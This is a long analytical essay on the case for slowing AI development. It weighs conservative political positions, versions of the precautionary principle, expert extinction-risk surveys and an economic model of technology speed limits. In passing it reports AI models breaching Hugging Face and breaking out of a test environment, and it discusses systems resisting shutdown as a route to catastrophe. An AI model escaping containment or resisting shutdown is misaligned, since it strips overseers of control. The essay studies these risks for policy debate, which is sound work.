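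The essay also rejects nostalgia. It appeals to an American tradition running from Alexander Hamilton to the two Roosevelts, in which responsible elites decide how much progress a country needs and of what kind. While AI was held back, the United States would rebuild its industry. That gives conservatism the direction Hayek found missing, but it also relies on officials having knowledge that Burke and Hayek thought nobody had. In every industry, they would have to judge which automation was too disruptive. The exceptions would be hard to apply too, since the same frontier model may both write contracts and help a laboratory.

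One writer wanted socialists and populist conservatives to oppose advanced AI together, as Sanders and Bannon later did. The Compact essay that calls Sanders's instincts conservative helps explain this surprising alliance. The older American left wanted a larger share for workers but also wanted to protect their way of life. Like conservatives, it did not hope to revolutionise society.

### Superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference

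Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and self-described conservative, argued for restraint at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. Miller said that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion, and he later posted the text of his talk online as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

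Miller put the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction at well over 50 percent. Because many listeners seem unconcerned by that risk, he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that an AI able to do any job as well as a capable person could also do the new jobs that economic growth creates. People would have no wages and would live on government payments, which he estimated would cost $20 trillion a year. The payments would last only as long as AI companies kept paying the taxes that funded them. AI tutors would pass their makers' values on to children, and AI companions would make human partners seem dull.

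Miller argues that a guaranteed income, which a socialist might welcome, would end the mutual dependence that holds families together. Better alignment research would not answer this objection, because the harm comes from AI that works as intended. But the argument assumes that AI would take every job, including those where customers would rather deal with a person.

He wanted a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, backed by treaties and by moral stigma against anyone who took part. When critics objected that China would carry on, he replied that the United States and China are racing toward the same disaster, and that neither will want to cheat once both recognize the danger. This argument works only if both governments think they would probably lose control. Suppose a government considers losing control ten times as bad as winning would be good. It would still rather try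 to build superintelligence than have nobody build it if it put the chance of losing control below one in eleven.

Miller said the talk went well, bringing good questions, interest from conservative media and an interview with Bannon's *War Room*. Other speakers at the conference also attacked AI, including Senator Josh Hawley, who spoke about unemployment. The response was cooler on LessWrong, where many readers work on AI safety. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, had hoped for common ground with conservatives but found that the talk demonised much of the AI safety community along with the companies. Miller answered that stigma was the main tool available and that technical safety work often served as cover for the industry. Attacking safety researchers may rally a conservative audience, but it also teaches that audience to distrust many of the people who have studied AI's dangers longest.

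### Regulation without a pause

Soon after the 2023 open letter, Peter Franklin, an associate editor of the magazine *UnHerd*, wrote on the British website ConservativeHome that conservatives should be cautious about irreversible change. But he opposed a halt because he thought that "slamming on the brakes at the first sign of trouble" was as unconservative as speeding towards danger.

Franklin doubted that language models understood anything, and traced the fear of a godlike AI to the materialist belief that minds are only arrangements of atoms. He also expected jobs to survive longer than people feared. Self-driving lorries could already handle almost all conditions, but a lorry still needs a driver if it can't drive itself 1 percent of the time. The same applies to office work. If an AI agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a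 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

He wanted strong, predictable regulation instead of a pause, with rules that would force developers to contain the effects of software failures. He thought such rules could attract business to Britain because companies fear sudden policy changes more than firm rules. If Britain stopped its research, he believed, Chinese researchers would "pause briefly to laugh in our direction" and continue, and Britain would lose its chance to understand the technology.

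His case against a halt was explicitly "for the time being", and parts of it have since weakened. OpenAI's models were able to breach Hugging Face whether or not they were conscious, and the company's agents now finish many research tasks without human help. But the argument for containing failures has become stronger, and a conservative can accept it without supporting a pause.

### Free enterprise and national strength

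Conservatives who oppose limits also have something to conserve, usually economic freedom at home or American power abroad.

A central question for defenders of the market is who should decide. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026), Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, tells AI leaders to look for solutions themselves and stop passing the problem to politicians. This is a fair challenge to executives who call for a slowdown while their companies train the next model. They answer that a company that slowed down alone would lose its place to a competitor.

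*AI Panic and COVID* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Patriot Post, calls for a pause on the panic instead of a pause on AI. The comparison to the pandemic is powerful for many American conservatives, who remember that governments quickly imposed emergency restrictions and that some were slow to lift them. The outlet is open to some oversight, though *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) holds that such oversight will be responsible and measured only if it respects capitalism.

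Trump combined the economic and national arguments in a series of posts on September 14. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and wondered when the leaders of any industry had ever asked for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Market conservatives can reply that large companies often like rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That is a good reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposals, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that Trump compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he has also dismissed.

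Trump accepts that the state may stop an AI company, but he wants to leave the decision to the president's judgement rather than to a general rule. He said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Hayek's complaint that conservatives care more about who holds power than about how to limit it fits this position fairly well.

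Advocates of national strength make a more careful case. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026), Noah Rothman of *National Review* criticises campaigners who model themselves on the nuclear freeze movement of the late 1970s and 1980s. That movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Hawks at the time argued that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate reductions. By the same reasoning, the United States would get better terms on AI by staying ahead than by stopping first. The comparison is weaker for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors, because nuclear weapons have no equivalent ability.

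These conservatives are often willing to restrict business. At a hearing that AEI described in April 2026, one witness compared supplying China with advanced AI chips to selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute wanted security standards for frontier laboratories and funding for the government offices that study AI. Someone concerned with national power can also support a slowdown. Hal Brands of AEI argues in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that Washington could limit the pace of frontier AI development if it made a serious effort to secure the same restraint from Beijing.

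Anthropic's proposals have so far won little support on this side. Amodei set out five areas for regulation at the end of November, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described their reception outside the company as "chilly".

### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

The same principles had already conflicted over a narrower question, whether states could enforce their own AI regulations. On May 22, 2025, the Republican-controlled House of Representatives passed a large budget bill with a clause that would stop them from doing so for ten years. At the time, New York and about half a dozen other states were preparing transparency rules.

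Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the clause's leading supporter in the Senate, appealed to free enterprise and national power. He argued that differing state rules would hold American companies back in competing with China. A group of 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended states' right to protect their own residents. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

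While the Senate was still considering the clause, Owen Yingling, a student at the University of Chicago, attacked it in *Compact*. Yingling recalls that during the Cold War, *National Review* sold buttons reading "Don't immanentize the eschaton!" The slogan, drawn from the work of the philosopher Eric Voegelin, was a warning against trying to build heaven on earth through politics. Yingling thinks the technological right is now trying to do that, and points to AI researchers and executives who would welcome machines as humanity's successors. This is a fair criticism of those people, but a member of Congress could vote for the clause just to give companies one set of rules.

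Yingling's argument from the Republican record is stronger. Republicans had supported narrow rules for new technologies, including a children's online privacy law, a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and a 2018 law that let the government block more foreign investment in critical technologies. He also argued that conservatives should know the risk of leaving the whole response to Washington. As a compromise, he suggested that the bar expire after two years. He believed AI models were doubling in scale every nine months. At that rate, they would grow about sixfold in two years but about ten-thousandfold in ten.

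Federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, is less helpful to either side than it first appears. States can usually try different policies and compare the results, but a company that trains one frontier model for the whole country may have to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so California could in effect regulate Texas. Federalism also concerns who makes the rules rather than how fast AI should advance. A senator could want rapid progress and still vote to let states protect children, so the 99 votes can't be counted as support for a slowdown.

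Both sides also claim to defend the family. Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in early 2025 that technology could help parents work from home and make education cheaper. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, reports her case but thinks the alliance she hoped for has already collapsed. He blames rival ideas of what a human being is, which the rush to build AI exposed. Some of his evidence, such as online gambling and abortion pills, has little to do with AI, but the disagreement he describes is real. American conservatives have inherited both a love of the frontier and a religious belief that people should accept certain limits.

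### Leo XIV and the common good

Pope Leo XIV belongs to neither camp, but his teaching carries weight with Catholic conservatives. On May 25, 2026, he published his first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, *Magnifica Humanitas*. In it he urged governments to slow AI development, according to Reuters' *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI* (2026). Wysocki notes in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026) that Leo was speaking of a pause long before the September debate.

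Pope Leo aims to "disarm AI". According to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), he wants to free the technology from military and economic interests, put companies under stricter national and international rules, and give ordinary people and communities a part in shaping it. He also objects to leaving AI data solely in private hands.

He signed the letter exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) calls a landmark. That encyclical responded to the industrial revolution. It defended private property against socialism, but insisted that employers owe workers a just wage and that the state must protect the poor. The new one also rests on human dignity and the common good, as Deseret News (2026) reports. In Catholic social teaching, people have worth regardless of how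 useful they are, and the economy exists to serve them. Governments are responsible for the common good, meaning the conditions that allow everyone to flourish. If competition advances a technology faster than people can direct it toward the common good, a government has a duty to restrain that competition.

Leo's case for slow change concerns whom the technology serves, so unlike Burke's, it would hold even if an expert could foresee every effect of AI. It also makes the direction of development more important than its speed, since developing AI slowly for the sake of profit or war would still be wrong.

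Catholic conservatives can accept all this and still oppose a slowdown. The Church distinguishes moral principles from judgements about how to apply them, and whether American restraint would benefit a Chinese government with less respect for human dignity is a question of application. Catholic teaching also includes subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do well. This principle supports state laws and counts against giving a world regulator more power than it needs.

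### The premises in dispute

Four premises separate the camps:

1. AI may soon escape human control, and people could not undo the harm.
2. Even AI that stayed under control would damage work, family and faith more than it helped them, if it came at the present pace.
3. Slowing down would not hand the technology to a worse power, either because China would slow down too or because nobody can win the race.
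4. The power a government needs to slow AI is less dangerous than the AI it would hold back.

The conservative case for a slowdown needs the third and fourth premises and either the first or the second. Miller accepts all four. Trump rejects the first outright and expects China to gain from any American restraint. In 2023, Franklin was willing to give regulators considerable power, but he wanted rules without a pause because he thought the danger was remote and China would continue regardless.

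A conservative can therefore agree with Miller about everything superintelligence would ruin and still oppose an American slowdown because they doubt China would join it. Brands's proposal is aimed at such conservatives. Verified Chinese restraint could change their minds, but it would not persuade those who fear regulators more than AI.

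## Does the precautionary principle justify limits?

Geoffrey Miller thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while Donald Trump calls the danger a hoax. Nobody can safely run an experiment to find out who is closer to the truth. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for decisions under this kind of uncertainty. They all hold that serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved that the harm will happen.

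The precautionary principle shaped German environmental policy in the 1970s and later spread through international treaties. Its supporters had cases like asbestos in mind, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease and got it too late to prevent much of the damage. But people use the name for quite different rules, only some of which would support a limit on AI.

### Three versions of the principle

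The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at the 1992 UN environment conference. Under Principle 15, when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 leaves open which measures they should take.

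In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. For AI, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is enough to support outside testing and compulsory incident reports. A pause would be much more burdensome, so it needs a stronger argument than the Rio Declaration provides.

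The strong version dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, applies to any threat to health or the environment, even one that is neither serious nor irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Oakeshott also put the burden of proof on innovators, but he asked for evidence that a change would be beneficial on the whole.

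How strict this burden is depends on the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says that proponents of an activity would have to prove safety up to some threshold, and that it is a misconception that they would need absolute certainty. It is reasonable to ask this of AI companies because they know more about their models than anyone else. Needing evidence of safety to get permission gives them a reason to look for it, whereas they may prefer not to know about risks if they can proceed until somebody else proves harm.

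Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the strong version of the precautionary principle to AI. They think governments should keep AI products off the market until their possible adverse effects "are fully understood", including any threat to human existence. Nobody fully understands any frontier model, so in practice this would ban them. The ban would also come too late, because a company can use a dangerous model internally before selling it. A fixed threshold that a company must meet before training a model, and again before using it internally, would be more workable.

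Druzin and colleagues also argue that international law already obliges states to act. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states' duty of care extends to "plausible indications of potential risks". But the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing it lacks sufficient international support. Their more modest claim, that the law permits limits, is easier to support. World Trade Organization judges have allowed governments to base health rules on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from respected sources, so a government that restricted AI could defend itself against trade complaints.

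The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a third version in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that when a technology puts humanity's existence at stake, people should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. A gambler may risk his own money, but nobody has the right to bet the existence of everyone else, including people not yet born. Humanity can also live without further improvements, so hoping for them can't justify the bet.

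Critics object that always giving pessimistic evidence extra weight distorts people's beliefs. Jonas's defenders can separate what people believe from how they act. Toxicologists usually set a safe dose for humans by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100, though they don't believe that humans are 100 times as sensitive. Similarly, a regulator could think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still plan for it.

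Jonas's rule gives limits the most support, but it works only if one of the choices has no bad prognosis. If a slowdown might also end in catastrophe, for example because a less careful developer took the lead, the rule doesn't determine which prognosis should count.

### Why the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein built this difficulty into a general objection to the strong version. It runs as follows:

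1. Under the strong version, nobody may take a step that might cause serious harm unless they can show that it is safe.
2. Restricting a technology is also a step, and it can cost lives by withholding benefits. Slow approval protects patients from badly tested drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them.
3. A restriction can create new dangers as well. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.
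4. So the people who propose a restriction usually can't show that it is safe either.
5. Leaving things as they are also carries risks, which is why people asked for the restriction.
6. The strong version therefore forbids the activity, the restriction and everything in between.

A company can't prove that its next AI model will stay under control, and a government can't prove that a pause would not delay a cure or help a rival state. If the precautionary principle requires the same burden of proof from both, it rules out both continuing development and pausing it.

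Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. With AI, this could lead them to overlook the benefits lost through delay. The same bias may also lead them to underestimate the risk of a machine escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, because no living person remembers such an event.

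Ignoring dangers that lack a minimum of evidence does not keep the precautionary principle from contradicting itself. As Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), if the harm from a precaution also meets that minimum, the principle both requires and forbids the precaution. The possibility that a unilateral American pause would let a less careful developer lead is at least as easy to support as many of the dangers that a pause is meant to prevent.

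Another reply is that a duty not to cause harm outweighs a duty to provide benefits. Steel rejects this too, because a government that passes a regulation is acting, and so causes any harm that results.

The objection defeats the strong version as a universal rule. It does not affect the Rio version, which forbids only one bad argument. It also allows for narrower rules that apply the principle only to some dangers, and philosophers have proposed two main ones.

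### Gardiner and the best worst case

Stephen Gardiner's repair of the principle begins with a choice, which Sunstein retells in *‘We simply do not know’*, a later article on uncertainty. Under option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. Under option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is plainly the better choice. The rule behind this, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

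As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. If one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, most of them taken from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
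3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, while the guaranteed minimum is acceptable.
4. The threats are realistic.

AI probably meets the condition about probabilities, at least in part. Sunstein wonders whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent and sees no basis for an answer. Some economists reply that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also reveal probabilities when they avoid traffic, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He allows that experts can often narrow the range, for example by agreeing that a risk lies between 1 and 5 percent. Better forecasts would weaken Gardiner's argument but would not remove every reason to focus on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown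 probabilities from a willingness to give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

People disagree most about the gains. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". This seems to me a decisive objection to a permanent prohibition, because almost everyone cares about a cure for cancer. It is a weaker objection to slowing development, because most of the gains would still come, though too late for a patient who will die next year. A defender of Gardiner can answer that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit could compensate for them. Human extinction is the best candidate for such an outcome.

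Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable. But the third condition also requires the cautious option to have an acceptable worst case. Option B in Gardiner's example meets this requirement because it carries no risk of being shot, but a slowdown in AI might not. If only some developers obeyed it, someone else could still build an uncontrollable system. The worst case would then be equally bad with or without the slowdown, and maximin would give no reason to prefer it. A slowdown that bound every serious developer would come much closer to meeting the condition.

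A small-scale loss of control is clearly a realistic threat, since AI systems have already broken out of a test environment. Extinction would take several further steps, including the development of a system that could resist being shut down and would have reason to. Critics of AI regulation dispute those steps. When California considered a bill on frontier AI safety in 2024, the trade group Chamber of Progress dismissed such scenarios as "speculative fiction". But Gardiner's condition requires only a credible threat, and the number of leading researchers who take the threat of extinction seriously is some evidence that it is credible.

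Steel makes a different objection, that Gardiner's rule is trivial. If a precaution sacrifices little and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, every sensible rule recommends it. When Gardiner's conditions are only partly met, as they are for AI, he gives no guidance on how much precaution to take.

Sunstein tries to fill the gap by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a sensible one would not, because the possible loss is small. With AI, both the benefits and the losses may be enormous. Sunstein warns that the best cases "may promise miracles", but even he, the best-known critic of the strong version of the principle, concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable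 against an unknown chance of genuine catastrophe when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He includes AI among his examples.

### Steel and proportionate precautions

Steel starts from the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. To make this a usable rule, a government specifies what harm it wants to prevent, how much evidence of the harm is enough, and what precaution it will then take. The precaution must be *consistent*, meaning that the same rule does not also count against it, and *efficient*, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

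Suppose the harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the required evidence is a scientifically credible way for it to happen. Security standards and outside testing easily pass the consistency test, because it is hard to see how they could cause such a loss. A pause by one country may fail it, because the pause could credibly allow a less careful developer to take the lead. A verified speed limit that covered all the leading developers would largely prevent this. It would still delay new medicines, but the rule is not meant to prevent that harm, so the delay doesn't make the rule contradict itself.

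The efficiency test then favours the least burdensome measure that would work. Many opponents of a slowdown believe that testing and security are enough to keep AI under control, which would make a speed limit an unnecessary burden. Supporters of a slowdown reply that nobody yet has a test that can show a highly capable model to be safe, so the less burdensome measures may not work. This is a disagreement about engineering, and better evidence could settle it.

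A less visible dispute is over which harm to prevent. If a government aims to prevent any great loss of life, delayed medicines count against the speed limit and the contradiction returns. Steel's tests can show whether a rule is coherent once someone has chosen the harm, but they don't determine which harm to choose. Someone most concerned about extinction and someone most concerned about today's patients could both apply his method correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Some philosophers doubt that any such repair can succeed. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses Martin Peterson's mathematical argument that any precise version of the principle is incoherent.

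Even so, Steel's approach is the most useful of these for policy, because it compares particular limits instead of asking whether to be cautious in general. It also answers a common complaint about the principle. AEI (2024) argues that precautionary frameworks designed for older AI models suit language models badly, and prefers rules for specific applications. Steel's tests would favor such rules wherever they worked, but the rules would do little about a model that a company uses only internally.

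### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strong version of the principle but restrict it to what they call ruin, a loss that can't be recovered from, as when a gambler loses everything and can't go on playing. For humanity, ruin would mean extinction or something equally permanent. Taleb and colleagues would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for all local or recoverable harm.

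Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If the chance of ruin is *p* in each period and stays the same, the chance of surviving *n* periods is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Each year looks fairly safe, and surviving it seems to justify taking the same risk again, but over the century catastrophe is more likely than not. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1 percent would raise the chance of surviving the century to about 90 percent.

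AI risk has this repeated form if every new frontier model, or every year of running such models, brings another chance of disaster. This could happen if developers keep building systems near the limit of what they can control. The risk per model could even grow. If it started at 1 percent and doubled with each generation, the chance of getting through six generations without disaster would be about 49 percent. A record without disasters would then offer little reassurance. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on such a record to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived.

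The risk does not accumulate if the danger lies in a single transition. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the first superintelligence will be misaligned, and that a well-aligned one would prevent any later disaster. Humanity then faces the 10 percent risk only once, though it is still a terrible risk.

Repeated risks do not build up to near-certain ruin if people learn fast enough to reduce them. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is about 2 percent. The risks from different models may also be linked, because the models may share one hidden flaw. If the same alignment method either works for all of them or fails for all of them, each success is some evidence that the next model will be safe too.

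Suppose that reaching some level of capability takes 20 more models and that each carries a 1 percent risk of ruin. The chance of getting there safely is about 82 percent whether it takes five years or twenty. Going slower improves the odds only if the extra time makes each model safer, so the argument from ruin for slowing down depends on what people would learn by waiting. The argument supports stopping more directly, because a model that nobody builds adds no risk.

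Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as infinitely harmful because it is permanent. Any chance of ruin would then outweigh every finite benefit. But if a slowdown also carries some tiny chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected harm and the calculation can't rank them, which is Sunstein's objection again. The argument is more convincing as a reason to give permanent losses very great but finite weight.

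Taleb and colleagues have a better answer to the charge of paralysis, which is that progress by trial and error works because most errors stay local. A person who crosses a road risks only their own life, and others can learn from the accident. On this view, governments should leave a hospital's AI scheduling system to ordinary regulation and keep the strict rule for systems that could copy themselves widely or control infrastructure that everyone depends on. Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing a source of danger to adding new interventions, which may have dangers of their own, so their argument fits a halt in training better than a powerful new world regulator.

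Taleb and colleagues, however, applied the strict rule to genetically modified crops because modified plants can spread beyond control. Sunstein thinks that applications of the principle to these crops now look "badly out of date". Taleb and colleagues could reply that years without a disaster don't prove safety, but that can be true of almost any new technology. People who use the argument against AI therefore need to show a plausible way for AI to cause ruin, not just point to its wide reach.

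### Tiny probabilities and expert estimates

Critics of worst-case reasoning worry that it would let anyone with a frightening enough story dictate policy. If the possible loss is huge, even a one-in-a-trillion chance might seem to outweigh every ordinary concern. People could also invent equally remote disasters that a precaution might cause, and the decision would then depend on who imagined the worse disaster.

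This objection is serious when losses are infinite, as in Taleb's argument, but much less so when they are finite. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, far too few to dominate public policy. A 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million. The objection therefore depends on whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny, and many experts think it is not.

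Druzin and colleagues cite 2022 research in which more than a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of a species-ending catastrophe at 10 percent or higher. But their notes cite two separate surveys, one of researchers who work on language and one by the research group AI Impacts, so the two figures may not describe the same people. Respondents who thought AI could cause a catastrophe may also have considered it very unlikely.

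When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 percent. Another question asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. A disaster can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result still suggests that many of them had no firm number in mind.

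There are other reasons to doubt these estimates. Skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and nobody has a record of past extinctions to check such forecasts against. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer these surveys, while those whose careers depend on it may prefer to think it safe. The estimates are also several years old. They predate the breach of Hugging Face and the rapid growth of AI research by AI, so newer answers might be higher or lower.

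These faults make the figures poor measurements, but they don't make the risk negligible. If the 5 percent estimate were a hundred times too high, the chance would still be one in 2,000, or four million expected deaths. To dismiss the danger as far-fetched, a sceptic has to argue that the researchers are wrong by a factor of many thousands. Some sceptics do believe this because they think the whole scenario is confused. They need to say where it goes wrong, since uncertainty alone could also mean that the estimates are too low.

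A rule could also require precaution only above some minimum probability, but then someone has to judge whether a risk has reached that threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds that such a rule is hard to apply when the question is whether AI can suffer, because nobody can confidently place a system above or below the threshold. The judgment is easier for catastrophe if the threshold is low. A person can be very unsure whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent and still be confident that it is more than one in a million.

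A government considering a particular limit most needs to know how much it would change the total risk, and even a perfect estimate of that total would not include this. A speed limit that lowered the chance of extinction from 5 to 4.9 percent would save eight million lives in expectation, but one that drove development to less careful companies and raised the chance to 5.1 percent would cause as many expected deaths.

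## What would be gained by going slower?

A slower pace lowers the risk from AI only if something useful happens in the extra time. People might find out that a system is dangerous before it is too late to turn back. Researchers might find a way to make a dangerous system safe. Governments, courts and employers might also prepare, so that the same system does less damage when it arrives. These gains depend on different kinds of work, so an extra year might bring plenty of one and hardly any of another. Advocates of a slowdown often treat them as one thing when they ask for "time".

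### What a year of waiting is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Unlike most versions of the precautionary principle, it quantifies the benefit of caution.

Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. If it is good, it is worth 20. If it is bad, it causes a loss of 100 that nobody can undo. Launching it now is worth

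0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

That is positive, so someone who had to decide today would launch. Now suppose they can wait a year, and that they value a result next year at 95 percent of the same result today. If they learn during the year whether the technology is good or bad, they launch only if it is good, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 20 = 17.1, which is 9.1 more than launching today. If they learn nothing, they launch anyway, a year late, and get 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, which is 0.4 less than launching today.

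Most years would fall somewhere in between. If *q* is the share of bad cases that the year reveals, waiting is worth

7.6 + 9.5*q*,

which is more than 8 once *q* passes about 4 percent. Tests that missed 95 out of every 100 dangerous systems would still justify the delay.

The threshold is so low because the possible loss is large and a year's delay sacrifices little. The example also makes three less obvious assumptions that favour waiting, namely that the tests raise no false alarms, that nobody else launches the technology in the meantime, and that the loss is permanent. If the tests also led people to abandon 5 percent of the good technologies for ever, the year would have to reveal about 13 percent of the bad cases to be worthwhile. If people could withdraw a bad technology after losing only 5, launching now would be worth 17.5, which is more than waiting a year would be worth even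 with perfect information. Option value is therefore a poor argument for delaying most AI products. A school can drop a bad tutoring app, and letting a few schools try it may be the quickest way to find out that it is bad.

The same example can include the other two gains, safety research and better institutions. Safety research can make a bad outcome less likely. If a year of it turned every bad case into a good one, waiting would be worth 19. That is more than perfect information would be worth, because people who only detect a bad technology still have to do without it. Better institutions can reduce the loss in a bad case. If they halved it to 50, waiting would be worth 12.35 even if nobody could tell the good cases from the bad.

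### A speed limit for a firm that undervalues harm

Now suppose a company receives all of the gains but bears only a tenth of the loss, because most of the harm falls on strangers. Launching now is worth 17 to the company, and it would wait only if the year revealed at least about 89 percent of the bad cases. If the year revealed between 4 and 89 percent of them, society would want to wait and the company would not, even though the company has the facts right.

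In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what rule a government should impose on such a firm. They distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by doing when they scale it up and see what happens, and by waiting when they keep the scale the same and see what effects emerge over time. Learning by doing is risky because, in their model, the firm can never scale back down. Learning by waiting delays the benefits. The two also interact, since a later discovery may change what an earlier test result meant, and some side effects may appear only when a technology has both grown large and been around for a while.

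In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or the harm. In each period the firm decides how far to scale up. Its payoff is *g*(*v*), where *v* is society's payoff and *g* is increasing and convex. The firm therefore does better when society does better, but it takes harm too lightly or gains disproportionately from success. It knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know how the firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

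An adaptive speed limit caps how far the technology may have grown by each date. To set the cap, the regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, and it updates the cap as new evidence comes in. The firm can go slower without penalty but can't go faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees society more in the worst case than the speed limit. Their proof starts with a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. With such a firm, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee society more than that path provides. The harder part is showing that the speed limit never delivers less. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the firm goes slower, it has seen some reason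 for caution, and a reason strong enough to restrain a firm that undervalues harm is strong enough for society too. Society therefore benefits from the firm's private information without having to make the firm reveal it.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to its own rule. A government might promise to lift a cap in two years, then learn something alarming and want to keep the cap. Firms that expect this will act in ways that influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible levels, only the adaptive speed limit both gives the best worst-case guarantee and leaves the regulator with no better rule to switch to later, whatever has happened by then. This is an advantage because legislatures can't bind their successors.

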